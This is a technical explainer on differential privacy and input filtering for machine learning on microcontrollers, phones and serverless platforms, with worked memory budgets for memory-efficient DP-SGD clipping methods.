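# Differential privacy and input filtering for machine learning under tight limits on memory, compute and state

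## The two defences, the three limits and where each cost falls

Differential privacy limits what a machine-learning model can reveal about any one record in its training data, and input filtering tries to catch or neutralise inputs crafted to make the model fail. Researchers usually evaluate both defences on servers with plenty of memory and fast processors. But many models now run on phones, on microcontrollers (small low-power chips with working memory typically in the kilobytes), or in serverless functions (code that a cloud provider starts on request, with capped memory and running time and no guarantee that data in memory survives between calls). Whether a defence fits one of these platforms depends first on which machine runs it, then on how much memory and time it needs and what it must keep between runs.

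### Two separate threats

Training leaves traces of the data in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Serverless AI Security* (Pathade, Dhimam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two attacks that exploit these traces. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training set, using the fact that models tend to be more confident on training examples than on new ones. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, an attacker who confirms that someone's record was in the training set learns that the person was diagnosed with it. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs sensitive training data from the model's outputs.

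A different problem is the adversarial example, an input that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets it wrong. The attacker needs no training records and does not change the model.

*TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on models small enough for microcontrollers, gives adversarial examples and model inversion the same score, 4.2 out of 10, on the security industry's standard severity scale. It rates adversarial examples as doing high damage to integrity, because they make the model's answers wrong, and none to confidentiality. For model inversion, the ratings are the reverse. The survey mostly assumes an attacker with physical access to the device, which lowers scores on this scale, so both threats would score higher for a model that anyone can query over the internet.

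Neither defence addresses the other's threat. Private training bounds the effect of any one training record, whereas an adversarial example changes only the input to a model that has already been trained. A model can meet a strict privacy guarantee and still misclassify a stop sign with a few stickers on it. Someone attempting membership inference can submit the record in question unaltered, which gives an input filter nothing abnormal to detect. A filter that detects repeated queries may slow an attacker who needs many of them, but it does not bound what a few answers reveal, and an attacker who copies the parameters off the device bypasses it.

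### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of a randomised algorithm. Two datasets $D$ and $D'$ are neighbours if one becomes the other when somebody adds or removes a single record. In the form that Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, use, an algorithm $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-DP if, for every pair of neighbours and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

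$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

For private training, $M$ is the whole training procedure and its output is the finished model.

When $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^1$, or about 2.72. If training without Anna's record produces a model with some given trait 10% of the time, training with her record produces one at most 27.2% of the time. It also does so at least 3.7% of the time, because the inequality holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that Anna's record was in the data can be at most about 73% sure after seeing the model. At $\varepsilon = 8$ that limit rises to 99.97%, which rules out very little, though an actual attack may fall far short of it.

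The $\delta$ term allows a small amount of outright failure. An algorithm that publishes each record in full with probability $\delta$, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$. On a million records with $\delta$ at one in a million, it exposes one person on average, so practitioners set $\delta$ well below one divided by the number of records. Every further use of the same data adds to the total $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and the data's owner has to track this privacy budget across runs.

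### DP-SGD in four steps

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a model by repeatedly taking a batch of examples, computing the gradient (the direction in which each parameter should move to reduce the error) and taking a small step. DP-SGD is the usual private version. With parameters $\theta_t$ at step $t$, a loss $\ell$ that measures the error, a clipping norm $C$, a noise multiplier $\sigma$ and a learning rate $\eta_t$, it repeats four operations:

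1. **Sample.** Draw a random batch $B_t$. In the standard analysis each record enters independently with a small fixed probability, and an outsider's uncertainty about who took part in a given step strengthens the guarantee.
2. **Clip.** Compute the per-example gradient $g_t(x_i) = \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_t; x_i)$ for each record in the batch, and shrink any that is longer than $C$:
$$\bar g_t(x_i) = \frac{g_t(x_i)}{\max\big(1,\ \lVert g_t(x_i)\rVert_2 / C\big)}.$$
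3. **Add noise.** Sum the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise and divide by the batch size:
$$\tilde g_t = \frac{1}{|B_t|}\Big(\sum_{x_i \in B_t} \bar g_t(x_i) + z_t\Big), \qquad z_t \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I).$$
4. **Update.** Move the parameters: $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \tilde g_t$.

With $C = 1$, a gradient of length 5 is scaled down to length 1, and one of length 0.5 is unchanged. Adding or removing a record then moves the sum by at most 1, however unusual the record. If $\sigma$ is also 1, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, which equals the most that one record can move the whole sum.

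The trainer must clip each example's gradient before averaging to bound that example's influence on the step. If it clipped only the batch average, one example with an enormous gradient could still dominate. Ordinary training software computes only the sum of the gradients over the batch, whereas plain DP-SGD stores a separate gradient for every example and so needs much more memory. Some variants avoid this storage.

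### Kinds of input filter

An input filter is any step that transforms, flags or rejects an input before anyone uses the model's answer. Some filters only transform inputs. They might blur an image slightly, reduce its number of colours or compress it again, to try to destroy a carefully tuned perturbation while leaving the image recognisable. These filters never reject an input, but they degrade harmless inputs as well as crafted ones.

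A stateless detector scores each input on its own and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The score may come from a small second network, or from running the protected model twice, on the original input and on a smoothed copy, and measuring how much the two outputs differ. This defence reduces accuracy by flagging some harmless inputs, and the share it flags is the false positive rate. At a rate of 1%, a service that receives 10,000 harmless requests a day rejects about 100 of them.

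Stateful detectors store a compact fingerprint of every query and flag new queries that are too similar to earlier ones. They can catch attackers who do not have a copy of the model, because finding an adversarial example without one usually takes a long series of queries, each nearly identical to the last. An attacker who has a copy can avoid this detection by searching offline and submitting only the finished input.

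How well any of these work depends on what the attacker knows. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it. This attacker can search for perturbations that survive a blurring step, or for an input that fools the model while keeping a detector's score low. To get past a stateful filter, the attacker can spread queries over many accounts or alter each one enough to change its fingerprint. A detection rate measured on a fixed collection of old attacks is weak evidence of how well a defence resists such an attacker. Pathade and colleagues, for example, report that their protection framework for serverless models detects 94.2% of attacks that follow known patterns.

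DP holds up much better against adaptive attackers, because its inequality holds for every set of outputs, whatever the attacker knows or computes. The difference matters most on small devices, which are often left where strangers can pick them up. Huckelberry and colleagues note that stealing a model makes both adversarial attacks and model inversion more effective, and they suggest keeping the parameters confidential as one defence against inversion. DP-SGD does not depend on that confidentiality, since its guarantee already covers publication of the parameters. Someone who reads the chip's memory therefore learns no more about any one training record than the bound allows. However, they also get the model and the filter, which is all they need to mount an adaptive attack.

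There is little evidence of any kind about input filters on the smallest chips. Huckelberry and colleagues counted about 347 publications on machine learning for microcontrollers between 2015 and 2023, of which 9 dealt with security. They left open how efficient preprocessing defences are on such hardware.

### Memory, time and state on current platforms

Peak memory is the most working memory a program uses at any one moment. A program that needs 300 KB for a millisecond fails on a chip with 256 KB, even if it uses far less the rest of the time. Serverless functions have a hard cutoff on running time, while on a device the limits more often come from deadlines and battery. Retained state is the data a program must keep from one run or request to the next, such as a stateful detector's fingerprints or the running total of a privacy budget.

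The Nano 33 BLE Sense Rev2, a small sensor board from Arduino, has 256 KB of working memory, 1 MB of flash storage and a 64 MHz processor. The three microcontroller boards that Huckelberry and colleagues compare have between 340 KB and 1 MB of memory and run at 120 to 216 MHz. They describe such chips as two to three orders of magnitude smaller than conventional systems, but the gap in memory is larger in their own table, where the phone and the Raspberry Pi have 8 GB each, roughly 8,000 to 24,000 times as much. At the top of the range, the STM32N6 from STMicroelectronics has 4.2 MB of memory, an 800 MHz core and an accelerator that performs up to 600 billion operations a second. The company designed the accelerator for inference, which means running a finished model, so it does not by itself make training practical. No operating system stops a long computation on these boards. Flash keeps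 its contents without power, but it is small, is shared with the program and wears out under constant rewriting.

An app cannot count on having gigabytes of a phone's memory to itself. According to Android Developers' *About memory management*, flagship phones have 12 to 16 GB, while a large share of mobile gamers have phones with 4 or 6 GB. Android 17 introduced memory limits for each app, starting with Google's Pixel phones, and Android Developers expect more manufacturers to apply them over the coming year to phones of all memory sizes. When an app passes its limit, the system compresses its memory, which slows the app down, and then terminates the app if its memory use keeps growing. From February 2027, apps that exceed Google Play's own memory thresholds may also become less visible in the store.

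Android gives apps in the background a tighter memory limit than the app on screen, and a phone would normally do any training in the background. The limit counts memory that the app has allocated for itself, including any that the system has compressed, but not pages that the system can reread from a file. An app can therefore keep most of its model's parameters from counting towards the limit by mapping them directly from storage. The gradients and intermediate results of training are not backed by a file, so they count in full. An edge board is simpler to plan for. The Raspberry Pi 5 has 1 to 16 GB of memory and a quad-core 2.4 GHz processor, and it runs a full desktop operating system with ordinary storage.

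Serverless limits differ widely between providers, and even between one provider's products. The figures below come from documentation current between June and October 2026: AWS's *Lambda quotas*, Google Cloud's *Quotas* and *Function timeout (1st gen)*, and Microsoft Azure's hosting guide for its China service.

| Service | Memory | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Lambda, standard function | 128 MB to 10,240 MB | up to 15 minutes |
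| AWS Lambda, Web Function | 2 GB | 30 seconds by default, up to 15 minutes |
| Google Cloud, 2nd generation | up to 32 GiB | up to 60 minutes for web requests, 9 minutes for events |
| Google Cloud, 1st generation | up to 8 GiB | 60 seconds by default, up to 9 minutes |
| Azure Functions, Consumption plan | 1.5 GB | 5 minutes by default, up to 10; web responses within 230 seconds |

AWS allots processor time to a standard function in proportion to its memory, with the equivalent of one virtual processor at 1,769 MB. A function with the minimum 128 MB therefore gets about 7% of a virtual processor. An operator who reduces a function's memory to save money also slows down the model and any filter in front of it.

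AWS describes Lambda as a service for short tasks that do not rely on state surviving between calls. Pathade and colleagues give the usual remedy of keeping persistent data in an outside database or object store. When a function has been idle, the provider has to load it again before it can answer. This delay is called a cold start, and whatever the function held in memory is lost. But AWS now offers small virtual machines that keep their memory and disk contents while suspended, for a total life of up to eight hours, and "durable functions" that can save up to 100 MB over one execution, in pieces of at most 1 MB.

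### Who pays, and when

DP-SGD changes only the training loop. The trained model has as many parameters as before, in the same format, and running it on a new input involves no clipping, noise or accounting. The privacy guarantee needs no upkeep either, because it also covers anything done with the finished model without going back to the private data. Let $f$ be any such use of the model, and let $T$ be any set of results. Then $f(M(D))$ falls in $T$ exactly when $M(D)$ falls in the set of models that $f$ maps into $T$. That set is one of the sets $S$ in the definition, so the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ apply to $f(M(D))$.

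The function $f$ might answer a million queries, copy the model to a million devices, or round the parameters to 8 bits so that they fit on a microcontroller. By this argument, compression is safe as long as it uses only public data. If an engineer tunes the compressed model on the private records again, that step needs its own clipping and noise and its own share of the privacy budget.

A filter, by contrast, adds most of its overhead with every request, on whichever machine receives it, although someone may have to train the filter or set its threshold in advance. A sensor that classifies one reading a second does so about 31.5 million times a year. A filter that adds one millisecond to each reading therefore uses close to nine hours of processor time a year, probably on a battery. In a serverless function, the filter adds latency and increases the time billed to the operator. Pathade and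 colleagues measured 8.7% more latency and 12.3% longer cold starts for their framework, which includes much more than input filtering.

A constrained device can therefore run a privately trained model without doing any private training itself. A company can train the model on a server, using as much memory and time as private training needs, and then ship it to a chip that could not have trained it. Running the model on the device takes the same memory and time as running a non-private model of the same size.

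The noise added by DP-SGD usually makes a model less accurate, and a developer who compensates with a larger model indirectly increases the memory and compute needed at inference. A more serious limitation is that DP-SGD on a server protects people only from those who see the model, because the server's operator still holds the raw records. If the records may not leave a phone or a sensor, training has to happen there, and the device has to supply all the memory and compute that DP-SGD requires. Other private methods add noise to each answer instead of to training, and these use computation and privacy budget on every query.

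Whoever deploys such a model must also trust whoever trained it. Ge and colleagues list ways a trainer could cheat to get a more accurate model, including weakening the clipping, reducing or reusing the noise, and applying the private steps to only part of the run. A device that receives the finished parameters cannot easily check for this. They propose that graphics processors compute the gradients while a protected area of the server's main processor generates the noise and spot-checks the results. On language models, this took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary private training. Cryptographic proofs of the whole run can take more than a thousand times the original computation, even for a model with 10 million parameters. Both methods add computation during training, so the device again does no extra work to run the model.

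### Two cases

Two examples will serve to test the defences against actual limits. The sizes are round numbers, but products on sale match both platforms.

Case A is a classifier with 100,000 parameters on a microcontroller with 256 KB of working memory, the amount on the Arduino board. At the usual 32 bits each, the parameters take up 400 KB, which is too much for working memory but fits in the board's 1 MB of flash. Rounded to 8 bits, they take up 100 KB and would leave 156 KB of working memory for the sensor data, the intermediate results, the radio software and any filter. If every parameter takes part in one multiplication per input, as in a simple fully connected network, a 64 MHz chip needs at least a millisecond or two to produce an answer, and a detector that runs the model a second time doubles that. The plain form of DP-SGD can't train the model on this chip even with a batch of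 one, because a single 32-bit per-example gradient takes up 400 KB, as much as the parameters. The chip can easily run a model that was trained privately elsewhere.

Case B is an image classifier with 25.6 million parameters, the size of the widely used ResNet-50, in a serverless function with 2 GB of memory and a 60-second limit. An AWS Web Function has exactly 2 GB of memory and accepts a 60-second timeout. Google's first-generation functions allow 2 GB and stop after 60 seconds unless the operator changes the setting. Azure's Consumption plan is too small. At 32 bits each, the parameters occupy 102.4 MB, about a twentieth of the memory. A server processor typically classifies one image in well under a second. These limits look generous for inference and leave room for a sizeable filter.

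Requests that share an instance also share its memory. An AWS Web Function handles up to 64 requests at once by default, which leaves roughly 30 MB for each after one common copy of the parameters, before counting the software itself. The operator can lower that limit but must then run more instances. Cold starts add delay, because fetching the parameters from outside storage takes about 1.3 seconds at the 625 megabits per second that AWS gives a standard function by default. Because nothing in Case B reliably survives between calls, a stateful detector has to keep its fingerprints in an outside database, which adds a network round trip to every request it checks.

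## Fitting private training into memory

DP-SGD requires the norm (length) of each example's gradient over all the parameters being trained, which ordinary training software never computes. In each step, that software runs the model forward on a batch, stores every layer's intermediate results (the activations), and then works backwards from the error to the first layer to compute the gradients. This backward pass sums the examples' gradients inside one matrix multiplication per layer, and the individual norms cannot be recovered from the sum. For example, two gradients of length 10 that point in opposite directions sum to zero.

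Plain DP-SGD therefore stores every example's gradient. For a model with $P$ trained parameters and a batch of $B$ examples, that takes $BP$ numbers, while ordinary training stores $P$. At 4 bytes a number, a batch of 64 in Case A needs 25.6 MB, a hundred times the chip's working memory. A batch of 32 in Case B needs about 3.3 GB, but the function has only 2 GB. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) reports that two libraries that store gradients this way could not fit even one example on a 24 GB graphics card when training GPT-2-large, a language model with about 770 million parameters.

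DP-SGD samples its batches at random, so $B$ is only the average batch size, which makes the problem slightly worse. With an average of 64, a few batches in every thousand hold more than 85 examples, so a program with just enough memory for 64 will eventually crash.

### Getting the same clipped sum with less memory

The simplest remedy is to process one example at a time. The trainer computes a gradient, measures and clips it, adds it to a running total and overwrites it with the next one. After the last example, it adds noise once and updates the model. This takes $2P$ numbers whatever the batch size, and it produces the same clipped sum, so neither the guarantee nor the accuracy changes. The drawback is that examples are no longer processed in parallel. Bu, Mao and Xu (2022), in *Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy*, call the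 approach "straightforward yet highly inefficient", which is fair for a graphics processor but less so for a microcontroller, which can do little in parallel anyway. As a compromise, a trainer can process small groups of examples and accumulate across them.

Fast gradient clipping, which Li and colleagues credit to Lee and Kifer, clips the gradients of the whole group of examples in two backward passes. The squared norm of a full gradient is the sum of the squared norms of its layers, so the first pass can build the per-example gradients of one layer, record their norms, and discard them before moving to the next layer. The recorded norms give each example's full gradient norm $n_i$ and its clipping factor $c_i = \min(1, C/n_i)$. The second pass is an ordinary backward pass on the reweighted loss $\sum_i c_i \ell_i$, with the $c_i$ held constant. Its gradient is $\sum_i c_i g_i$, which is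 exactly the sum of the clipped gradients.

For a layer with $d$ inputs and $p$ outputs, the extra storage for $B$ examples is $Bpd$, and only the largest layer matters. In GPT-2, that layer is the table that turns each of about 50,000 tokens into a vector of 768 numbers. Li and colleagues estimate that its per-example gradients take roughly 1.5 GB for ten examples.

Li and colleagues' own method, ghost clipping, obtains the norms without building the per-example gradients of linear layers at all. Take one linear layer with weights $W$ and one example that passes through it at $T$ positions, such as the tokens of a sentence. At position $j$ the layer receives a vector $a_j$ and puts out $s_j = W a_j$. Let $e_j$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $s_j$, which the backward pass computes anyway. Changing the weight $W_{uv}$ changes output $u$ at position $j$ in proportion to $a_{j,v}$,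 so the example's gradient is

$$G = \sum_{j=1}^{T} e_j a_j^{\top}.$$

Squaring every entry, adding them up and changing the order of the sums gives

$$\lVert G \rVert^2 = \sum_{u,v}\Big(\sum_j e_{j,u}\,a_{j,v}\Big)^2 = \sum_{j,k}\Big(\sum_u e_{j,u}e_{k,u}\Big)\Big(\sum_v a_{j,v}a_{k,v}\Big) = \sum_{j,k} (e_j^{\top} e_k)(a_j^{\top} a_k).$$

The right-hand side needs only two $T \times T$ tables of inner products, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients. With a single position, it reduces to $\lVert e \rVert^2 \lVert a \rVert^2$. If $a = (3, 4)$ and $e = (1, 2)$, the formula gives $5 \times 25 = 125$. The full gradient has entries 3, 4, 6 and 8, whose squares also add up to 125.

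Ghost clipping therefore stores $2BT^2$ numbers instead of $Bpd$, but still needs the second backward pass. For GPT-2's token table and a text of 128 tokens, it stores 32,768 numbers per example instead of 38.6 million. In Li and colleagues' tests, ghost clipping was about three times as memory-efficient as Opacus, a widely used library that stores per-example gradients, and could fit batches almost as large as in non-private training.

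In *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings*, El Mais, Chehab and colleagues (2026) measured the saving on two small language models, using batches of 24 texts of up to 128 tokens. Peak memory fell from 19.0 GB to 6.8 GB for GPT-2 and from 14.3 GB to 4.7 GB for the smaller DistilGPT2. Non-private training used 5.5 GB and 3.8 GB respectively. Accuracy was the same to two decimal places with either clipping method, as expected when both compute the same sum.

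They also found a trap. GPT-2 and many similar models use one matrix twice, to turn tokens into vectors at the input and to turn vectors into token scores at the output. Its gradient is a sum of two parts, and

$$\lVert g_{\text{in}} + g_{\text{out}} \rVert^2 = \lVert g_{\text{in}} \rVert^2 + \lVert g_{\text{out}} \rVert^2 + 2\langle g_{\text{in}}, g_{\text{out}} \rangle.$$

Standard ghost clipping treats the two uses as separate layers and leaves out the last term. If the two parts of the gradient point the same way, the true norm is up to $\sqrt{2}$ times the computed one, so a "clipped" gradient can be 41% longer than the privacy analysis assumes. *Delving into Differentially Private Transformer* (2024) gave a formula, phantom clipping, for the norm of a shared embedding's gradient that doesn't require building the gradient. El Mais and colleagues later computed the missing term by building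 the gradients, which raised DistilGPT2's training time from 110 to 877 minutes. They know of no way to avoid this and recommend separate matrices, which add 38.6 million parameters (about 154 MB).

Let $x_j$ be the token at position $j$, $u_j$ the gradient with respect to that token's input vector, $h_k$ the vector that enters the output layer at position $k$, and $\delta_k$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores at that position. By the same algebra as above, the missing inner product is $\sum_{j,k} \delta_{k,x_j}\,(u_j^{\top} h_k)$. Computing it requires more $T \times T$ tables but no full gradient, so low-memory clipping works with shared matrices, provided the software includes this term.

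A more basic weakness of ghost clipping is that its memory use grows with $T^2$. A convolutional layer, the usual building block of image models, applies the same small weight matrix at every position of the image, so $T$ is the number of output positions. In the first layer of VGG, an older image model, $T$ is $224 \times 224$ for a standard image. The two tables would hold about 5 billion numbers, or 20 GB for one image, to find the norm of a gradient with fewer than 2,000 entries. Bu and colleagues report that ghost clipping alone could not fit one such image into memory.

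Mixed ghost clipping chooses the method that needs less memory for each layer. It uses the ghost formula where $2T^2 < pD$ and builds the per-example gradient elsewhere. Here $T$ is the number of output positions, $p$ is the number of output channels, and $D$ is the number of inputs that each output position sees. The choice varies because early layers in image models have many positions and few weights, while late layers have the reverse. Private training of large image models with this method took 1% to 10% more memory than non-private training. On VGG19 with small images, the largest possible batch was 18 times what Opacus could fit.

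Book-keeping, a later refinement, removes the second backward pass. It keeps the output gradients $e_j$ from the first pass and, once it has the clipping factors, uses both to compute the clipped sum directly. Mulrooney, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Memory-Efficient Differentially Private Training with Gradient Random Projection* that this avoids the extra computation but uses more memory. The stored output gradients take up $BTp$ numbers in every layer, whereas the other methods can delete them as they go, so book-keeping is a poor choice for a machine that is short of memory.

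Another shortcut gives each layer its own clipping norm, as in the per-layer version of ghost clipping that *FlashDP* (2025) describes. The software can then clip a layer's gradients without waiting for the norm across all layers. This changes the algorithm, because an example's total contribution can reach $\sqrt{\sum_l C_l^2}$ over layers with clipping norms $C_l$. With fifty layers each clipped to 1, the total can reach about 7.1, and the noise must be scaled to match.

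### Estimating the norm instead

For long texts, even the smaller of $pd$ and $2T^2$ is large in every layer. In *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026) estimate the norm instead of computing it exactly. Their method, DP-SGD-RC, draws a random matrix $R$ with $p$ rows and $k$ columns, whose entries have mean zero and variance $1/k$. The squared norm of $R^{\top} G$ then equals that of $G$ on average. Since $R^{\top} G = \sum_j (R^{\top} e_j)\,a_j^{\top}$, the software can shrink each output gradient from $p$ numbers to $k$ before multiplying by the inputs, without ever forming the full $p \times d$ gradient.

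The table compares the extra storage for one example of 4,096 tokens in a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, with $k = 32$.

| Method | Extra numbers for a batch of $B$ | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Store all per-example gradients | $Bpd$, in all layers at once | 4.2 million in this layer alone |
| Fast gradient clipping | $Bpd$, one layer at a time | 4.2 million |
| Ghost clipping | $2BT^2$ | 33.6 million |
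| Mixed ghost clipping | the smaller of those two | 4.2 million |
| Randomized clipping | $BkT + pk$ | 0.2 million |

Including the small product $R^{\top} G$ brings the count for randomized clipping to 0.26 million. The ranking depends heavily on sequence length. For this layer, ghost clipping takes less memory than fast clipping below about 1,450 tokens. At 128 tokens, ghost clipping stores 32,768 numbers and randomized clipping about 70,000, so the randomized method saves no memory on a device that classifies short messages or sensor readings.

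Ullah and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, Meta's language model with about a billion parameters, on texts of 4,096 tokens. At $k = 32$, the peak memory for a layer fell by 15% to 40%. The 40% reduction was for the model's largest layer, 8,192 by 2,048, with two examples per processor. It leaves out the parameters, the optimiser's data and everything kept for other layers, which a whole training run also has to hold. In the same layer, the memory needed for the norm calculation fell by 99%. The peak fell much less because every method has to hold the layer's inputs and output gradients, which in the table's example come to another 16.8 million numbers.

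Accuracy hardly changed from standard DP-SGD. At $\varepsilon = 2$, the model classified 95.6% of BBC news articles correctly, up from 94.1%. It answered 61.3% of questions exactly right with either method. Its ROUGE-1 score for summarising legislation, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, fell from 0.483 to 0.480.

The privacy analysis has to change because the estimate can be too low. Suppose the clipping norm $C$ is 1 and a gradient of length 2 is estimated at 1.6. The trainer divides the gradient by 1.6 and adds a vector of length 1.25 to the sum. The usual guarantee that no record can move the sum by more than $C$ then fails. Ullah and colleagues treat the ratio of true to estimated norm as a random quantity and average the privacy loss over it. The ratio's distribution depends on the private gradient, so they replace it with a worst case over all possible gradients.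 A special accounting program then adds up the privacy loss over the training steps.

The correction is small at sensible settings. For $\varepsilon = 0.7$, the noise multiplier rose from 4.073 to 4.354, about 7%. News accuracy was 64.3% instead of 67.1%, but it varied by five to seven points between repeated runs, so the difference is little evidence of a real loss. At $\varepsilon = 2$, making the estimates cruder by reducing $k$ from 32 to 8 raised the noise multiplier from 1.82 to 3.16 and lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 88.0%. The paper recommends a $k$ of 32 to 64. An ordinary DP-SGD accountant understates $\varepsilon$ for this method.

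### Training or storing fewer numbers

None of these clipping methods removes the accumulator, which holds one number for every trained parameter. The optimiser may store more, and Adam, the most common one, keeps two running averages per parameter. If all this doesn't fit in memory, the developer has to train fewer parameters or store something smaller than a gradient.

The most drastic option is to freeze every layer but the last. The software then doesn't have to run a backward pass through the frozen layers or store their activations. Those layers must come from training on public data, or from private training whose privacy loss the developer counts toward the total budget. If someone trained them without noise on the same private records, training the last layer privately does not protect those records.

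This works when the frozen layers already produce useful features, and fails badly otherwise. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 at $\varepsilon = 8$ to turn tables of facts about restaurants into sentences. When they trained every parameter, the model scored 63.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text. When they trained only the top two blocks, which is still more than the last layer, it scored 26.9.

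Low-rank adapters (LoRA) did much better in the same test, scoring 63.4 with about 150,000 of 125 million parameters trained. An adapter leaves a weight matrix frozen and adds a trainable correction, the product of two thin matrices, one with $r$ columns and the other with $r$ rows. For a 2,048 by 2,048 layer with $r = 4$, this means training 16,384 numbers instead of 4.2 million, and the gradients, accumulator and optimiser state shrink in proportion. The memory for activations does not shrink in proportion, because the backward pass must still go through the frozen layers to reach the adapters.

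*Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (Kunwar and Gupta, 2026) reduces the parameter count further with tensor-train adapters, which build the correction from a chain of very small arrays. For a 768 by 2,304 matrix in GPT-2, the smallest version tested has 324 parameters, compared with 6,144 for LoRA of the same rank. Averaged over ranks, the tensor-train adapters had 65,600 trained parameters and LoRA had 497,700. On a set of company emails at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the tensor-train adapters reached a perplexity of 27.5 (lower is better), against 29.3 for LoRA and 28.8 for training the whole model.

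The memory saving is modest. At a batch size of 32, the per-example gradients shrink from about 64 MB to 8 MB, while the frozen model takes up nearly 500 MB. A more serious problem is that Kunwar and Gupta's printed formula takes the norm of an example's token gradients stacked side by side, but clipping should use the norm of their sum. If two tokens have the same gradient, of length 1, the sum has length 2 but the stacked vector has length only 1.41. Over $T$ tokens, the formula can underestimate the norm by a factor of up to $\sqrt{T}$. If their code follows the printed formula, the stated $\varepsilon$ does not hold, and the comparison with LoRA is not at equal privacy.

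DP-GRAPE, from Mulrooney and colleagues, keeps all the weight matrices trainable and compresses their gradients. During the backward pass, it multiplies each example's gradient for an $m \times n$ weight matrix by a random matrix and keeps the $r \times n$ result. It then clips that result, adds the noise, runs Adam on the compressed version, and expands only the final update to full size. For each layer, gradient storage falls from $Bmn$ to $Brn$ and Adam's storage from $2mn$ to $2rn$. The random matrix takes almost no memory because it can be regenerated from a seed. Unlike randomized clipping, DP-GRAPE needs no new privacy analysis, because it measures and clips the compressed gradients exactly and the random matrix does not depend on the data.

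With DP-GRAPE, a batch of 40 took 24.4 GB on RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million parameters. The same batch took 78.1 GB with DP-Adam, the private version of Adam that stores per-example gradients. DP-GRAPE also fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters on an 80 GB processor, where DP-Adam ran out of memory with a single example. On the RoBERTa tasks, DP-GRAPE's accuracy averaged a point higher than DP-Adam's. Accuracy was mixed for image models trained from scratch, with a loss of 2.5 points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

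Zeroth-order methods such as DPZero and DP-ZO train without computing gradients. The trainer picks a random direction, shifts all the parameters slightly forwards and then backwards along it, and uses the change in each example's loss to estimate the slope in that direction, which is a single number per example. The trainer clips these slopes, sums them, adds noise and moves the parameters along the direction by the resulting amount. This method needs no backward pass and hardly any more memory than running the model. But DPZero needed about ten times as many steps as DP-GRAPE, and Mulrooney and colleagues consider such methods suitable only for fine-tuning.

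They compared the methods on RoBERTa-Large at $\varepsilon = 6$, with 512 training examples per class. The tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI and MNLI).

| Method | Stored per example | SST-2 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam without privacy | no separate gradient | 93.1% | 86.4% | 81.4% |
| DP-Adam | full gradient | 91.6% | 81.5% | 76.3% |
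| LoRA with DP | adapter gradient | 91.0% | 81.0% | 72.8% |
| DP-GRAPE | compressed gradient | 93.3% | 83.5% | 76.7% |
| DPZero | one slope | 92.2% | 77.8% | 67.4% |

The choice makes little difference on the easy task, but on MNLI the method that stores the least scores almost nine points below DP-Adam. All of these results come from large pretrained models on server hardware, so they are weak evidence of how a network with 100,000 parameters would perform.

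### The two cases in full

A reasonable estimate of total memory, at 4 bytes a number, is

$$M \approx 4\,\big[\,P_{\text{all}} + (1 + s)\,P + m\,(A + K)\,\big] \text{ bytes}.$$

Here $P_{\text{all}}$ is the total number of parameters, $P$ is the number being trained, and the 1 stands for the accumulator. The optimiser keeps $s$ numbers per trained parameter, where $s$ is 0 for plain SGD and 2 for Adam. The trainer processes $m$ examples together, storing $A$ activations and $K$ numbers for clipping for each. If it processes one example at a time, $m = 1$ and $K = P$.

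In Case A, one gradient and the accumulator take 0.8 MB, about three times the chip's 256 KB. The parameters add 0.4 MB and Adam another 0.8 MB, for a total of 2 MB before activations. Ghost clipping would remove the 0.4 MB gradient, but the accumulator alone still exceeds the chip's memory, so no clipping method makes full training fit. The STM32N6, with 4.2 MB, could fit full training if it processed one example at a time.

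A last layer with 64 inputs and 10 classes has 650 parameters, including biases. One gradient and the accumulator take 5.2 KB, a 32-bit working copy of the layer adds 2.6 KB, and Adam adds 5.2 KB, for a total of 13 KB. The frozen layers, at 8 bits, occupy about 99 KB, so roughly 144 KB remain for activations, sensor data and the rest of the program. Storing a separate gradient for each example in a batch of 64 would take 166 KB, which would not fit.

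The last layer doesn't need a stored gradient. It has a single position, so the squared norm of its gradient, including the biases, is $\lVert e \rVert^2(\lVert a \rVert^2 + 1)$, where $a$ holds the 64 inputs and $e$ the 10 output gradients. The chip can compute this, scale the output gradients, and add their product with the inputs directly to the accumulator.

If training only the last layer is too weak, a rank-2 adapter on a 256 by 256 layer would have 1,024 parameters and need about 8 KB for a gradient and an accumulator. The chip would also have to run a backward pass through every layer above the adapter. A zeroth-order method has to update the parameters in working memory, where they take 200 KB at 16 bits and leave 56 KB for everything else.

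Case B has more memory, 2 GB, which is enough to process examples one at a time. The parameters, gradient, accumulator and Adam's averages take 512 MB. The convolutions in ResNet-50 produce about 11 million numbers for a standard image, and the steps between them roughly double that, so activations add about 90 MB. The total is 0.6 GB. A batch of 32 does not fit with any of the clipping methods, or in non-private training, because its activations alone would take 2.9 GB.

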